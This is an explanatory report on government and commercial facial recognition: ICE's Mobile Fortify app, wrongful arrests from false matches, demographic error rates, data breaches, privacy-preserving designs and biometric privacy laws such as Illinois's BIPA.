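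Searches have increased since then. Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars* reported more than a thousand searches of passport photos over two years. Searches of the immigration database, which holds photos of foreign nationals, rose from 11 in 2023 to 110 in 2024. Police still search these databases far less than their own custody photos, which they searched 252,798 times in 2024.

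The Conservative MP David Davis told Wilding and Hymas that there was "no explicit legislative basis" for using face recognition in the UK, and that people had not provided their passport photos for this purpose. Tony Porter, a former surveillance camera commissioner, objected that passport holders hadn't known about the searches. The government now acknowledges them. In *Passports*, a parliamentary answer, the Home Office minister Jones (2026) wrote that the Passport Office may run searches for the police in serious cases, such as sexual offences, violence, organised crime and threats to national security. She added that passport photos do not go into databases for live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist.

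This restriction to serious cases is a policy, and ministers have wanted to change it before. In October 2023 Chris Philp, then policing minister, announced plans to use passport photos in all burglary, theft and shoplifting investigations. In December 2025 the government began consulting on a new legal framework for police face recognition, which could put firmer limits into law. Officers have to send each request to another agency, which probably keeps the number of searches down because they can't run one on impulse.

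### How the airport service works

The United States has gone further by letting officers in the street search identity photos from a phone. The app they use depends on the Traveler Verification Service, which CBP built for a much narrower purpose. DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Traveler Verification Service* (2018) explains that Congress had ordered CBP to record arrivals and departures using biometrics.

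For a departing flight, CBP gathers the photos it already has of people on the passenger list, from passports, visas and earlier border crossings, and computes templates from them. ID Tech's *Privacy Impact Assessment Details Phase II of DHS’s Biometric Border Screening Program* (2018) also describes the search at the gate, which covers only these passengers. Limiting the search this way helps prevent false matches. For example, a passenger who looks exactly like a wanted person in another city won't be mistaken for them, because the wanted person's photo isn't among those searched.

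US citizens can decline the photo and have an officer or airline employee check their passport instead. CBP's stated policy is to delete citizens' photos within 12 hours, though it keeps foreign travellers' photos far longer. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airport passengers, claims to delete citizens' face data within 24 hours, according to the ACLU of Wisconsin. These limits made the service easier to defend, because citizens could refuse and their photos added little to what the government already had.

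### From the gate to the street

Immigration officers have used the facial recognition app Mobile Fortify since May 2025. The public learned of it in late June, when 404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People* gave details from leaked emails. In one email, ICE told its deportation officers to use the app on people "whose identity ICE officers do not know", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

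An officer photographs someone's face with a phone, and the photo goes to the Traveler Verification Service. If the service finds no match, the officer can photograph the person's fingertips with the same phone. The app sends those prints to IDENT, the main DHS biometric database, and can also read the text on an identity document. If there is a match, the officer may see the person's name, date of birth, nationality and immigration number, and whether a judge has ordered their deportation. Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight* also lists possible citizenship, visa overstays and family relationships.

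The matching software comes from NEC, whose algorithms have done very well in NIST's tests. Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* reported that DHS confirmed NEC as the supplier in its 2025 inventory of AI systems. ICE says it doesn't own or run the AI models. An ICE officer in a car park relies on the same CBP systems that check travellers at the border.

The table compares what happens to a US citizen at the gate and in the street. The details of the app come from the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, Biometric Update and 404 Media.

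| | Airport gate | Mobile Fortify |
|---|---|---|
| Faces searched | Passengers expected on the flight | Reportedly 200 million images |
| Can the person decline? | Yes | No |
| Who sees the result | The airline learns whether to let the passenger board | The officer may see personal and immigration details |
| How long DHS keeps the photo | Up to 12 hours, by CBP's stated policy | 15 years, even without a match |

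A January 2026 lawsuit by Illinois and Chicago put the number of uses at more than 100,000 nationwide, or roughly 400 a day since May 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet*. The number of people scanned may be lower, because an officer may scan the same face twice.

### How many faces the app searches

On a street, there is no passenger list to narrow the search, so the app needs a much larger gallery. *Inside ICE's Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images* describes user manuals, seen by 404 Media, that give the gallery's size as 200 million images. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reported that the government databases behind the app contain more than 1.2 billion face images.

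These figures don't necessarily conflict. DHS can hold 1.2 billion images, many of them repeat pictures of the same travellers, and still compare each scan with a smaller set. The larger number is how many photos DHS could put into a gallery.

Even with the smaller figure, the search is far harder than matching a passenger's face at a boarding gate. At a false match rate of one in a million, it would return about 200 wrong matches, so DHS needs a much stricter threshold than the gate does. If that threshold rejects a poor photo of someone who is moving or unwilling, officers can still try to identify the person by fingerprint.

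It is also unclear whose details the app displays. DHS wrote that officers see biographic information if a face matches a photo on the "Fortify the Border Hotlist", but it didn't say who is on that list, according to Just Futures Law. The group points to reports that the app has shown agents that someone was a US citizen, which suggests that it can return details of people who have no immigration case.

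### What happens to the new photo

DHS set out its rules for the app in a Privacy Threshold Analysis, a short screening document dated February 2025, before officers began using the app. 404 Media obtained the document through a freedom of information request. ICE does not let people refuse a scan, and officers may use the app on people "regardless of citizenship or immigration status". Officers don't have to tell people how DHS will use the photo.

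The app keeps nothing on the phone, but CBP stores every photo and fingerprint for 15 years, along with the location. The records go into the Automated Targeting System, which CBP uses to assess the risk posed by travellers and cargo. Even if a photo matches no one at the time, DHS might compare it with the picture from a visa application years later and learn where the applicant was on the day an officer stopped them.

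Officers can already search the Automated Targeting System by face. According to EPIC's *Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit against DHS, they can upload a picture to a "Super Query" just as they would enter a name or Social Security number. They can also build galleries from photos linked to suspicion, and a picture an officer enters for one gallery stays available for later ones. DHS usually keeps records in the system for 15 years, but it can keep some intelligence records for 30 years and watchlist matches for 75.

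Data that ICE collects on the street can also feed into CBP's border screening, as Kimery (2026) reports from Maine court records in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*. ICE confirmed in an April 2026 letter to Congress that it collects biographic and biometric information on people its officers deal with, including those they don't arrest, and treats it as an official government record.

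Nicole Cleland, one of the plaintiffs in EPIC's lawsuit, believes this is how she lost her fast-track border pass. In January 2026 she was following immigration officers by car in Minnesota to observe them when a Border Patrol agent called her by name and told her he had "facial recognition". Three days later DHS revoked her pass without giving a reason. The timing supports her suspicion, but it doesn't show which tool identified her, because agents were also recording number plates, which can be used to find the owner's name.

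### Two wrong names

The best-documented error happened in Oregon in 2025, when officers used Mobile Fortify to identify a woman they had detained during an immigration raid. The app gave them two different names, both wrong. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* cites a CBP official's testimony, which is stronger evidence than a complaint from someone who disputes a match.

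The officers could tell that at least one of the two answers was wrong, since she couldn't be both people. A single wrong name would have looked like any other result, and officers who relied on the app without checking it another way could easily have missed the error. One case can't establish how often the app is wrong, and neither can the 100,000 uses, because nobody has published how many of those scans led to correct identifications.

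ICE has reportedly told lawmakers that officers can let a face recognition match overrule a person's documents. Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE treats a match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status, and that an officer may disregard a birth certificate if the app indicates that the person isn't a citizen. DHS describes the results more modestly in its AI inventory, where the systems "return possible matches", according to a copy of the entry on DHS AI Explorer, an independent website. CBP, which developed the app, doesn't treat face recognition as definitive either. In a letter to DHS with other groups, EPIC (2025) pointed out that CBP checks federal identity documents when there is a problem with a match.

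A match also can't settle someone's citizenship, even when it finds the right person. The app retrieves records, which can be wrong or out of date, for example if they come from a visa application the person made before becoming a citizen. ICE's claim therefore holds only if both the face match and the record are right. A birth certificate can be forged or belong to someone else, but that is a reason to check it along with the app's result.

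### The weakened privacy reviews

In the preliminary February 2025 analysis, the privacy officers of CBP and ICE concluded that Mobile Fortify was "privacy sensitive" and needed both a full Privacy Impact Assessment, which examines a system's risks in detail, and a public notice describing the records it keeps. ICE hasn't published a separate assessment for the app and instead cites a 2019 assessment of its enforcement database. Biometric Update objects that the 2019 assessment covers biometrics only from people already known to ICE, whereas the app is meant to identify people ICE doesn't know.

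DHS could argue that the Automated Targeting System's public notice, last revised in 2012, already covers the app, because one of its listed purposes is broad enough to include using the data to "assist in the enforcement of the laws enforced or administered by DHS". But the notice also lists the kinds of people whose records the system may hold, and EPIC stresses that these are mainly travellers, crew members and traders. Someone an officer scans outside a supermarket may be none of these.

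Two internal policies would have made the app harder to introduce, but both went out of use in the month DHS wrote its analysis. The 2023 face recognition directive, which DHS removed from its website, banned using the technology for "wide-scale monitoring" or to target people solely for exercising their constitutional rights. A 2016 policy on mobile apps, which DHS now labels archived and outdated, required the department to document and justify any collection of sensitive personal data. EPIC argues that DHS has rescinded both.

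According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, WIRED reported in February 2026 that DHS approved the app after dismantling its centralised privacy reviews. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an outside body that would normally examine a programme like this, has also lost most of its members and can do little. In June 2026, Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* noted that the full assessment still hadn't appeared.

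### Versions for local police

In November 2025, 404 Media revealed that CBP had launched an app called Mobile Identify for local police in the 287(g) programme. An officer scans a face, and the app displays an instruction either to contact ICE or to let the person go. The app was later no longer available in Google's app store, and in February 2026 Just Futures Law couldn't tell which police departments, if any, were using it.

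A similar tool, the ICE Task Force Module, came to light in June 2026. It compares a face with more than 250 million DHS and State Department records, Techdirt reports. It then shows the officer either an instruction not to detain the person for ICE or a reference code for getting more information from ICE. 404 Media's *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* reported that more than a thousand local agencies could get it. A DHS document gives a launch date of September 2025, but there is no public count of the agencies that have it.

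Showing local officers only an instruction protects privacy somewhat, because they can't browse a stranger's immigration history, but it also hides information that could expose a mistake. An officer who saw that the app had matched a 20-year-old to a 50-year-old's record would know something was wrong, but an officer with only a reference code has to rely on ICE to notice. Nathan Freed Wessler of the ACLU told 404 Media that the app would push local police into immigration decisions "that they are untrained for".

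### The government's case for the app

DHS justifies Mobile Fortify mainly by its speed. According to the department's AI inventory, the app makes it quicker to identify people and organise information about them, which supports immigration enforcement, authorised investigations and the protection of victims. In emails, ICE also stressed that officers can take fingerprints with a phone instead of carrying a separate scanner. In the privacy analysis, DHS cites immigration statutes as its authority and links the app to President Trump's January 2025 order on immigration enforcement.

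The argument is strongest when officers already have a lawful reason to detain someone who has no documents or gives a false name. A correct match could spare that person a trip to a detention centre for fingerprinting. It could also help officers release a citizen quickly, which is an argument for including citizens' passport photos in the gallery.

Most of that benefit doesn't depend on the app's most intrusive features. Officers could release a citizen after a correct match and delete the scan the same day, as CBP says it does at the airport. If the aim is to find people with deportation orders, DHS could search only their photos, and the smaller gallery would produce fewer false matches. DHS could then no longer confirm that someone is a citizen, or identify people who have overstayed a visa but have no order against them. It may think those uses justify searching the larger gallery,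 but it hasn't argued this in a full public assessment.

### One search for the whole department

In February 2026, DHS asked companies about a single system for searching biometrics across CBP, ICE, TSA, the immigration benefits agency, the Secret Service and its own headquarters, according to Biometric Update's *DHS signals major expansion of biometric matching infrastructure*. WIRED reported that the system would compare faces, fingerprints and irises, and handle both identity checks and investigative searches. It would support watchlists, detention and deportation. An ICE investigator could then search photos that people supplied with work permit applications, using the same system that checks passengers at an airport.

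Incompatible templates are an obstacle. WIRED noted that DHS would probably have to convert its old records to a common format, recompute them with a new algorithm or build software to translate between systems. Recomputing templates for more than a billion images would be a huge job.

DHS also has a poor record with projects like this. It has spent years trying to replace IDENT with a system called HART. Route Fifty's *DHS building consolidated system for biometric data* (2019) described plans for HART to combine information from DHS and its partner agencies into "a comprehensive profile" of a person. The project missed another deadline in October 2026. DHS still describes IDENT as its current system and depends on fingerprint technology from the French company Thales, according to Kimery's *DHS biometric overhaul remains tied to Thales as HART deadline passes* (2026). In July, DHS was still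 only making a market inquiry for a smaller project, a single tool for the staff who check uncertain matches by eye, according to Biometric Update's *DHS looks to consolidate aging biometric examination tools*.

The House Intelligence Committee has urged US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) to gather more biometrics at land borders so that it can track travellers and "build profiles" (Kimery, 2026, *US House intelligence report urges CBP to use land border biometrics*). This would collect data on more people who cross by car or on foot and never pass an airport camera.

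## False matches, leaks and designs that store less

A false match does the most harm when police treat it as an identification. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026) counted 15 people in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested after relying on a false match. That list omits Alain Vizcay Osorio, who went to jail in 2024 over a cheque fraud in Kentucky, so the known total is at least 16. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he hadn't been at the bank.

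Nobody keeps an official count of wrongful arrests that followed false face matches in the US. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reported at least nine in March 2026, when the ACLU's list was already longer. Both counts are probably too low, because people who don't know that police ran a face search can't report it. One woman's 2021 arrest became public only in April 2026. We can't calculate an error rate from these cases, because there is no national figure for how many searches US police run.

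Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, spent six months in jail after police in Fargo, North Dakota, linked her to bank fraud (Ratanpal, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*, 2026). She is suing for $10 million (ABC News, *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match*, 2026). Jalil Richardson of North Carolina was held for nearly three months and lost his job, his home and custody of his children.

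### From a search result to an arrest

Robert Dillon, a crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, describes his case in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026). Its claims are allegations, but many quote police records.

In November 2023 a man tried to lure a young girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. An officer used his phone to photograph the security footage on a computer screen. The pictures were blurry, and the man's face was turned and partly in shadow. The lead investigator sent images to nearby agencies. In December a sergeant at the sheriff's office replied that a face recognition program had found a "93% match on facial features" to Dillon. According to the complaint, the sergeant didn't mention how many other candidates the search had returned.

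The investigator phoned Dillon, who said he lived more than 300 miles away, had never visited the town and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. In January another officer showed six photos to the restaurant's manager. She had been busy that night and hadn't seen or heard the whole encounter, but she picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure. Two days later a search of number-plate cameras found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the date of the crime.

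The case then lay idle for six months. When the investigator applied for a warrant, he cited the 93% match and the manager's choice. He left out the plate search, Dillon's denial and the manager's remark that the suspect was a regular customer. A judge signed the warrant the next day, and a deputy arrested Dillon at home in August 2024. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

A bank investigator, not the police, started the search that led to Kimberlee Williams. Yu and Wessler recount in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* that someone impersonated bank customers in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. The investigator emailed a security camera image to Crimedex, a mailing list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran the image through face recognition software and sent back the name and photo of Williams, who lived in Oklahoma.

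The investigator told police in the first county that software had identified Williams, but not who had run it or how. Police handling the cases in the other two counties heard only that the suspect was "recognized" as Williams, who was a suspect in the first county's investigation. Detectives compared the photos by eye, thought the two women looked similar and obtained warrants without telling the court about the software search.

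In June 2021 Williams went with her daughter to deliver food to a military base, where a routine identity check turned up the warrants. She spent six months in jails in two states. Social media posts tagged with her location could have shown that she was in Oklahoma at the time of the thefts.

A company's own gallery can also lead to an arrest. Police in Reno, Nevada, arrested Jason Killinger after the Peppermill casino matched his face, according to Burt (2026) in *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR*.

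### Why searches find look-alikes and witnesses confirm them

If the culprit isn't in the gallery, the top result of a search is the stranger who looks most like the culprit, and a larger gallery usually contains a closer lookalike. Florida's statewide system, FACES, held over 38.5 million images in 2022, including driving-licence photos. At a false match rate of one in a million, searching that many images would produce about 38 false matches. The ACLU initially said that this system had misidentified Dillon, though his amended complaint doesn't name the database.

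The size of the galleries may also explain why so many of those wrongly arrested lived far from the crime. A look-alike can come from anywhere the gallery covers, whereas a detective's list of suspects is mostly local. An address hundreds of miles away is therefore a good reason to doubt a match.

The "93%" in Dillon's case was a similarity score, not the probability that he was the culprit. That probability also depends on how many people in the gallery look similar and whether the culprit is in the gallery.

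Showing a face-search match to a witness mostly repeats the software's comparison instead of checking it independently. Police build a photo line-up by choosing "fillers", innocent people who resemble the suspect. When the suspect comes from a face search, the software has selected him because he resembles the culprit, so he is likely to be closer to the witness's memory than the fillers are, even if he is innocent.

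Such a choice may prove little. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a witness picks the real culprit 80% of the time and an innocent suspect chosen for reasons other than resemblance 10% of the time. A pick then multiplies the odds of guilt by eight. If the witness would pick an innocent look-alike 60% of the time, the same choice multiplies the odds by only about 1.3, though the witness may be honest and certain in both cases.

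Line-ups of this kind contributed to more than half of the ACLU's 15 cases. Detroit and Indiana now prohibit arrests based only on a face match followed by a photo line-up. Evidence unrelated to appearance, such as fingerprints, phone location or payment records, would be better.

Police departments often have a rule that a match is only a lead. Jacksonville Beach and the Kentucky department in Osorio's case both had one, but the rule didn't prevent the arrest in either case. In November 2026 a federal judge let Osorio's lawsuit proceed, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The case could now determine whether the detective, who denies wrongdoing, is liable for the arrest.

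### Differences by sex, age and origin

NIST's first large study of these differences, published in 2019, used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, all from State Department, DHS and FBI databases. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* acknowledges that false match rates for people from East Africa were up to 100 times the baseline, but adds that nearly all country comparisons outside Somalia still had rates below 1%. A 1% rate may be tolerable when a bank checks one customer against one document, but in a search of a million-person gallery it would mean about 10,000 false matches.

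A 2022 NIST presentation shows how this affects searches, using one Canon algorithm and a gallery of 1.6 million border photos. NIST used a threshold that gave one false positive per 1,000 searches for men aged 30 to 45, and applied the same threshold to everyone else.

| Age | False positives per 1,000 searches, male | False positives per 1,000 searches, female |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 15 | 10.7 | 30.5 |
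| 15 to 18 | 6.9 | 27.9 |
| 18 to 21 | 4.7 | 24.8 |
| 21 to 30 | 2.6 | 17.3 |
| 30 to 45 | 1.0 | 8.8 |
| 45 to 60 | 0.4 | 7.3 |
| Over 60 | 0.6 | 12.4 |

A buyer who knew only the figure for middle-aged men would underestimate false positives for teenage girls by a factor of about 30. The gaps between groups differ for other algorithms, so the table shows the risk of fixed thresholds but doesn't describe the whole market.

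The newest tables in NIST's *FRTE Demographics* date from March 2025. They compare 50 groups, defined by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes, with the threshold set to give an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000. NIST reports each algorithm's best and worst group and the ratio between them. It says these false matches occur even with excellent photos, and that one cause can be too few pictures of a group in the software's training data. The effect grows in a search if both the gallery and the people searched for include many members of that group.

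Some products have improved greatly. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* says that the top-ranked algorithms show very small differences in the latest tests. IDEMIA Public Security says it reached the top tier for fairness in false positives in August 2026, though its announcement gives no rates by group.

Most of the people known to have been wrongfully arrested this way are Black. Higher false match rates are a plausible reason, and so is the make-up of mugshot galleries, which depends on whom police have arrested before. But Dillon is white, and even software with equal error rates across races would return look-alikes when the culprit isn't in the gallery.

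### When the software rejects the right person

The more common harm in verification is a false rejection, which can stop someone from opening an account, claiming a benefit or signing in. NIST traces many of these failures to how the photo is taken. Poor lighting can leave dark skin underexposed or fair skin overexposed, and a camera at the wrong height captures very tall or short people at an angle. Better lighting and adjustable cameras help reduce these failures, as do better algorithms.

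The checks also tend to reject the same people repeatedly. If a check rejected 2% of genuine users at random, only one in 2,500 would fail twice in a row. But someone whose appearance has changed since their licence photo, or whose phone has a poor camera, may fail every time. Transgender people in Brazil feared this, and people with facial disfigurements have reported similar trouble elsewhere. A public agency can therefore learn little from an average error rate about how many people it has permanently shut out.

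Age checks also turn away some young adults, because sites leave a safety margin. In NIST's "Challenge 25" test, the software clears only people it judges to be at least 25, to reduce the chance that a minor gets through. The best algorithm in May 2026 had a false positive rate of 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

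How much a rejection matters depends on whether the person can prove their identity another way. If a clerk can inspect their passport, the rejection causes only a short delay, but someone with no office nearby and no way to make a video call may lose the service.

### Leaked faces and documents

In 2019 hackers stole traveller photos from Perceptics, a subcontractor working on a CBP face recognition trial at the Texas border. The DHS inspector general reported the following year that Perceptics had copied the images to its own network without CBP's permission. Security on CBP's own computers cannot protect photos that a supplier has copied elsewhere.

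The chat service Discord had a similar breach in September 2025, when hackers got in through an outside supplier of customer support. Some users had sent identity documents to support staff to appeal decisions about their age. Discord announced in October that about 70,000 users' document photos might have been exposed. The hackers claimed to have over 2.1 million, along with other data totalling 1.5 terabytes, according to *Discord confirms 70000 government IDs exposed in third party breach* (2025). Discord disputes their figures.

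The table lists these incidents alongside some larger ones. The figures for the other three come from security researchers at vpnMentor, the people who published the Outabox claims, and Tea itself.

| Incident | What got out | Reported number |
|---|---|---|
| CBP subcontractor, 2019 | Travellers' face images | About 184,000, at least 19 of them posted online |
| Suprema, access-control company, 2019 | Fingerprints, face data and passwords in an unprotected database | 27.8 million records |
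| Outabox, supplier to Australian clubs, 2024 | Visitors' face data and driving-licence scans | Over 1 million records, by the publishers' claim |
| Tea, US dating-safety app, 2025 | Selfies, identity documents and pictures from posts and messages | 72,000 images, about 13,000 of them from verification |
| Discord, 2025 | Identity document photos | About 70,000 users, or 2.1 million photos by the hackers' claim |

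These numbers measure different things. The Suprema figure counts records of every kind, and the researchers found the database open but didn't show that thieves had copied it. A smaller leak can also do more damage per person. A thief with a picture of someone's passport could use it for fraud or to identify the owner in other pictures.

Storing only templates gives limited protection, because researchers can train a second neural network to turn a template back into a picture of a face. In 2018 Guangcan Mai and colleagues tested such pictures against the software that had made the templates. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, the software matched about 95% of them to the original photo and 58% to a different photo of the same person. An attacker needs the templates and some access to the software, and results vary between systems. But a company that leaks unprotected templates should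 assume that attackers may be able to reconstruct the faces.

### Why deletion is hard to check

Deleted data can't leak, but even an inspection like the IRS's at ID.me could miss copies left in backups, error logs, support tickets or a subcontractor's files. An auditor can check only the places they know about.

Tea's privacy policy said the company deleted verification selfies after review, but the breach exposed old ones. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission accused the photo-storage company Everalbum of keeping pictures it had promised to delete when users closed their accounts. In both cases, users learned that their pictures had been kept only after a breach or an investigation.

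Even when a company honestly follows its deletion policy, data may be exposed before it is deleted. Fortune (2026) reported that Discord had run a small test with Persona in which users' information could be stored for up to seven days. Keeping data for a week is much better than keeping it for three years, but a hacker who stays inside the system can copy each day's submissions before they are deleted.

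### Matching on the phone and deleting at once

Several designs reduce how much face data a service holds. They apply only to faces that people submit to services using them, so they don't affect photos already scraped. Clearview, for example, can still search its copies of a person's pictures even if that person's bank handles their selfie carefully.

The most familiar design keeps the template on the user's phone. With Apple's Face ID, the phone computes the template, stores it in a protected chip and does the comparison there. Apple says the chance that a random stranger could unlock a phone is less than one in a million. A website that relies on Face ID receives cryptographic confirmation that someone unlocked the device, but never receives the face data. This design has also helped Apple in court against a BIPA claim.

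Storing each face template only on its owner's phone removes the central gallery that hackers could steal or police could search. But the phone confirms only that a face matches the one enrolled on it, so a bank still has to establish once who that person is, often with a selfie and an identity document. Someone who knows the phone's passcode may also be able to enrol another face. And a government can't compare templates held on separate phones to catch a fraudster using a hundred names.

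Immediate deletion suits checks that can't happen on the user's phone, such as comparing a face with an official photo. The service receives the selfie, gets the result of the comparison and erases the image. A later breach exposes little, but the company can't investigate a disputed match or look for duplicate applicants. Users also need a way to check that the company deleted the photo.

### Revocable templates and encrypted matching

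Revocable templates let a service replace stolen face data, somewhat as a bank replaces stolen passwords. The service scrambles each template with a secret key. In a simple version, the template is a list of numbers x, the key is a rotation R, and the service stores Rx instead of x. Rotating two templates by the same R doesn't change the distance between them, so the software can compare Rx with Ry as it would x with y. After a leak, the service chooses a new R, and the stolen templates no longer work there. If every service uses a different key, thieves also can't match records across services.

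In this version, anyone who steals R can reverse the rotation. More secure versions also discard some information, for instance by keeping only whether each rotated number is positive or negative. This makes the original harder to recover, but it can make matching less accurate and doesn't help if photos leak.

Homomorphic encryption goes further by letting a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer without decrypting anything. The server can then compare two face templates while both stay encrypted, and only the holder of a separate key can read the score.

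Comparing encrypted face templates used to be far too slow for practical use. In 2018 Vishnu Boddeti reported a method that took about 0.01 seconds per comparison, with little loss of accuracy. A user would hardly notice that delay during verification. Each encrypted template took up 16 kilobytes, about eight times as much as 512 ordinary four-byte numbers.

Searching a large gallery takes longer. Joshua Engelsma, Anil Jain and Boddeti later searched 100 million encrypted templates in about 500 seconds, after compressing the templates, which made them slightly less accurate. If the time grows in proportion, searching 1.2 billion would take about 100 minutes on the same equipment. That would be too slow for an officer waiting in the street, but an investigator could wait.

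Encryption protects the gallery from a thief who doesn't have the key, but it doesn't stop the operator from misusing the system. An agency with the key can search for a protester's face as easily as for a murderer's. Encryption also leaves the error rates roughly unchanged, so a search can still return a look-alike.

### Credentials that prove only an age

Many services that ask for a face need only one fact, such as whether the user is over 18. A digital credential can supply that fact alone. A government or bank checks the person once and puts a digitally signed statement on their phone. The phone later shows a website the "over 18" part, and the website checks the signature without needing the person's name, date of birth or photo.

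Two websites that receive the same signature can still tell that they have the same visitor. The issuer can prevent this by supplying a batch of credentials and letting the phone use each one once. But if the issuer keeps a record of the credentials and the websites share what they received, together they could still trace the person.

A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting the phone prove that it holds a validly signed credential without showing the signature. In 2024, Matteo Frigo and Abhi Shelat of Google described a system that works with signatures governments already use. A phone took about 1.2 seconds to produce a proof for a standard mobile identity document, depending on the size of the credential.

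Credentials don't remove every face check. The issuer may still want a selfie before it provides a credential, and a teenager could borrow a parent's unlocked phone. People without a suitable phone or document need another method. Websites may also ask for more information than they need once asking is easy, and a user who wants the service may press "accept".

The European Union is building both a general wallet for such credentials and a separate age-check app. A 2024 regulation requires each member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, though using it is voluntary. Germany will probably be slightly late. In November 2026, ID Tech reported that Germany's upper house, the Bundesrat, had approved the necessary law ahead of a launch in January.

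The European Commission published a first design for the age app in July 2025 and began testing it with Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Spain. A second version that October let people use a passport or identity card to get the proof of age. Websites receive only confirmation that the user is old enough, so a breach like Discord's would expose no identity documents from people who used the app. Users appealing age decisions had sent Discord's support staff the documents that leaked, so this protection depends on websites accepting the app's proof in appeals too.

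## Laws that limit what companies may collect and sell

Companies have little reason to adopt designs that store less face data unless a law or a lawsuit makes storing it costly. The United States has no general federal law on what companies may do with face data, so the main limits come from state laws. Illinois passed the most influential of these, the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), in 2008.

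### What BIPA requires

Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) covers scans of face geometry, as well as fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the eye or hand. It excludes photographs, so a company can store someone's picture without permission under the act, but it needs permission before it computes a face template from the picture. Companies have argued that templates made from photographs should also be excluded. Judges have mostly rejected that reading, which would leave faces with little protection.

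Before collecting a template, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long. It must also get a written release, which can be an electronic signature. These requirements also apply to companies that buy templates. An employer may require workers to sign the release as a condition of employment, so a worker who objects to a face scan may have to accept it or lose the job.

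The company must also publish a retention schedule. It must destroy the data once it has served its original purpose or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. This rule is probably why three-year limits are common in the policies of verification companies such as Persona and Yoti.

Illinois's BIPA lets a company disclose a person's face template if the person consents, if the disclosure completes a financial transaction the person requested, or if a law, warrant or court subpoena requires it. But the company may not "sell, lease, trade, or otherwise profit from" the template, even if the person consents. Read literally, the ban on profiting could outlaw every business built on face recognition. In a 2021 case against Microsoft, a federal judge read it more narrowly, as a ban on giving others access to biometric data in return for something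 of value.

BIPA exempts state and local agencies, and their contractors while working for them. An Illinois sheriff could hire BI2 to scan prisoners' irises without either of them breaking this law. The exemption doesn't include contractors of federal agencies such as ICE, though those companies may have other defences under federal law. BIPA also exempts banks and other institutions covered by the main federal law on financial privacy. That exemption extends to a bank's affiliates, but the text doesn't mention outside companies that a bank hires to check selfies.

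### Who can sue, and for how much

Most privacy laws depend on a regulator with the time and will to enforce them, but BIPA lets individuals sue. They can recover $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if these are higher, plus legal fees. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that they don't have to show harm beyond the violation. This matters for face data because few people could prove that a stored template had harmed them.

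In a 2023 case against the restaurant chain White Castle, the court went further and counted every scan as a separate violation. A worker who scans a finger to enter a building could then claim damages for each scan. Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* gives the example of Reginald Clay, who alleged about 1,500 fingerprint scans at the railway company Union Pacific. At $5,000 per scan, his claim could have reached $7.5 million.

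In 2024, Illinois began counting a company's repeated collection of the same data from the same person by the same method as one violation. This change overturned the White Castle decision, according to Inside Privacy. A federal appeals court decided in April 2026 that the new rule also applies to cases that were already pending, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026). The ruling reduced the most that Clay, the plaintiff, could recover for the repeated collection to $5,000.

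The amendment still leaves sellers more exposed to liability than employers. It counts repeated disclosures as one violation only when they go to the same recipient, so a company that gave a template to twenty customers could face twenty claims from one person. It also doesn't specify how to count violations of the ban on selling. But a judge may be able to award less than the listed amounts, because the Illinois Supreme Court hasn't settled whether they are mandatory, as the Northern District of Illinois noted in *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation*.

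### Texas, Meta and Google

The Texas law, in the state's *Business and Commerce Code*, resembles BIPA, but individuals can't sue under it. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. A company must inform people and get their consent before capturing face geometry for a commercial purpose, though not necessarily in writing. It must destroy the data within a year after that purpose expires. Even with the person's general consent, it may not sell or disclose the data except in a few cases, such as to complete a financial transaction the person requested or to respond to a police warrant.

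The Texas law has been in force since 2009, but the state didn't bring a case under it until February 2022, when it sued Meta. In 2011 Facebook introduced a feature, on by default, that suggested names for people in photos. The Texas Attorney General says the company ran face recognition on virtually every face in uploaded photos for more than a decade. Meta settled the case by agreeing to pay $1.4 billion over five years. At $25,000 per violation, that would cover only 56,000 violations, though the case concerned millions of Texans.

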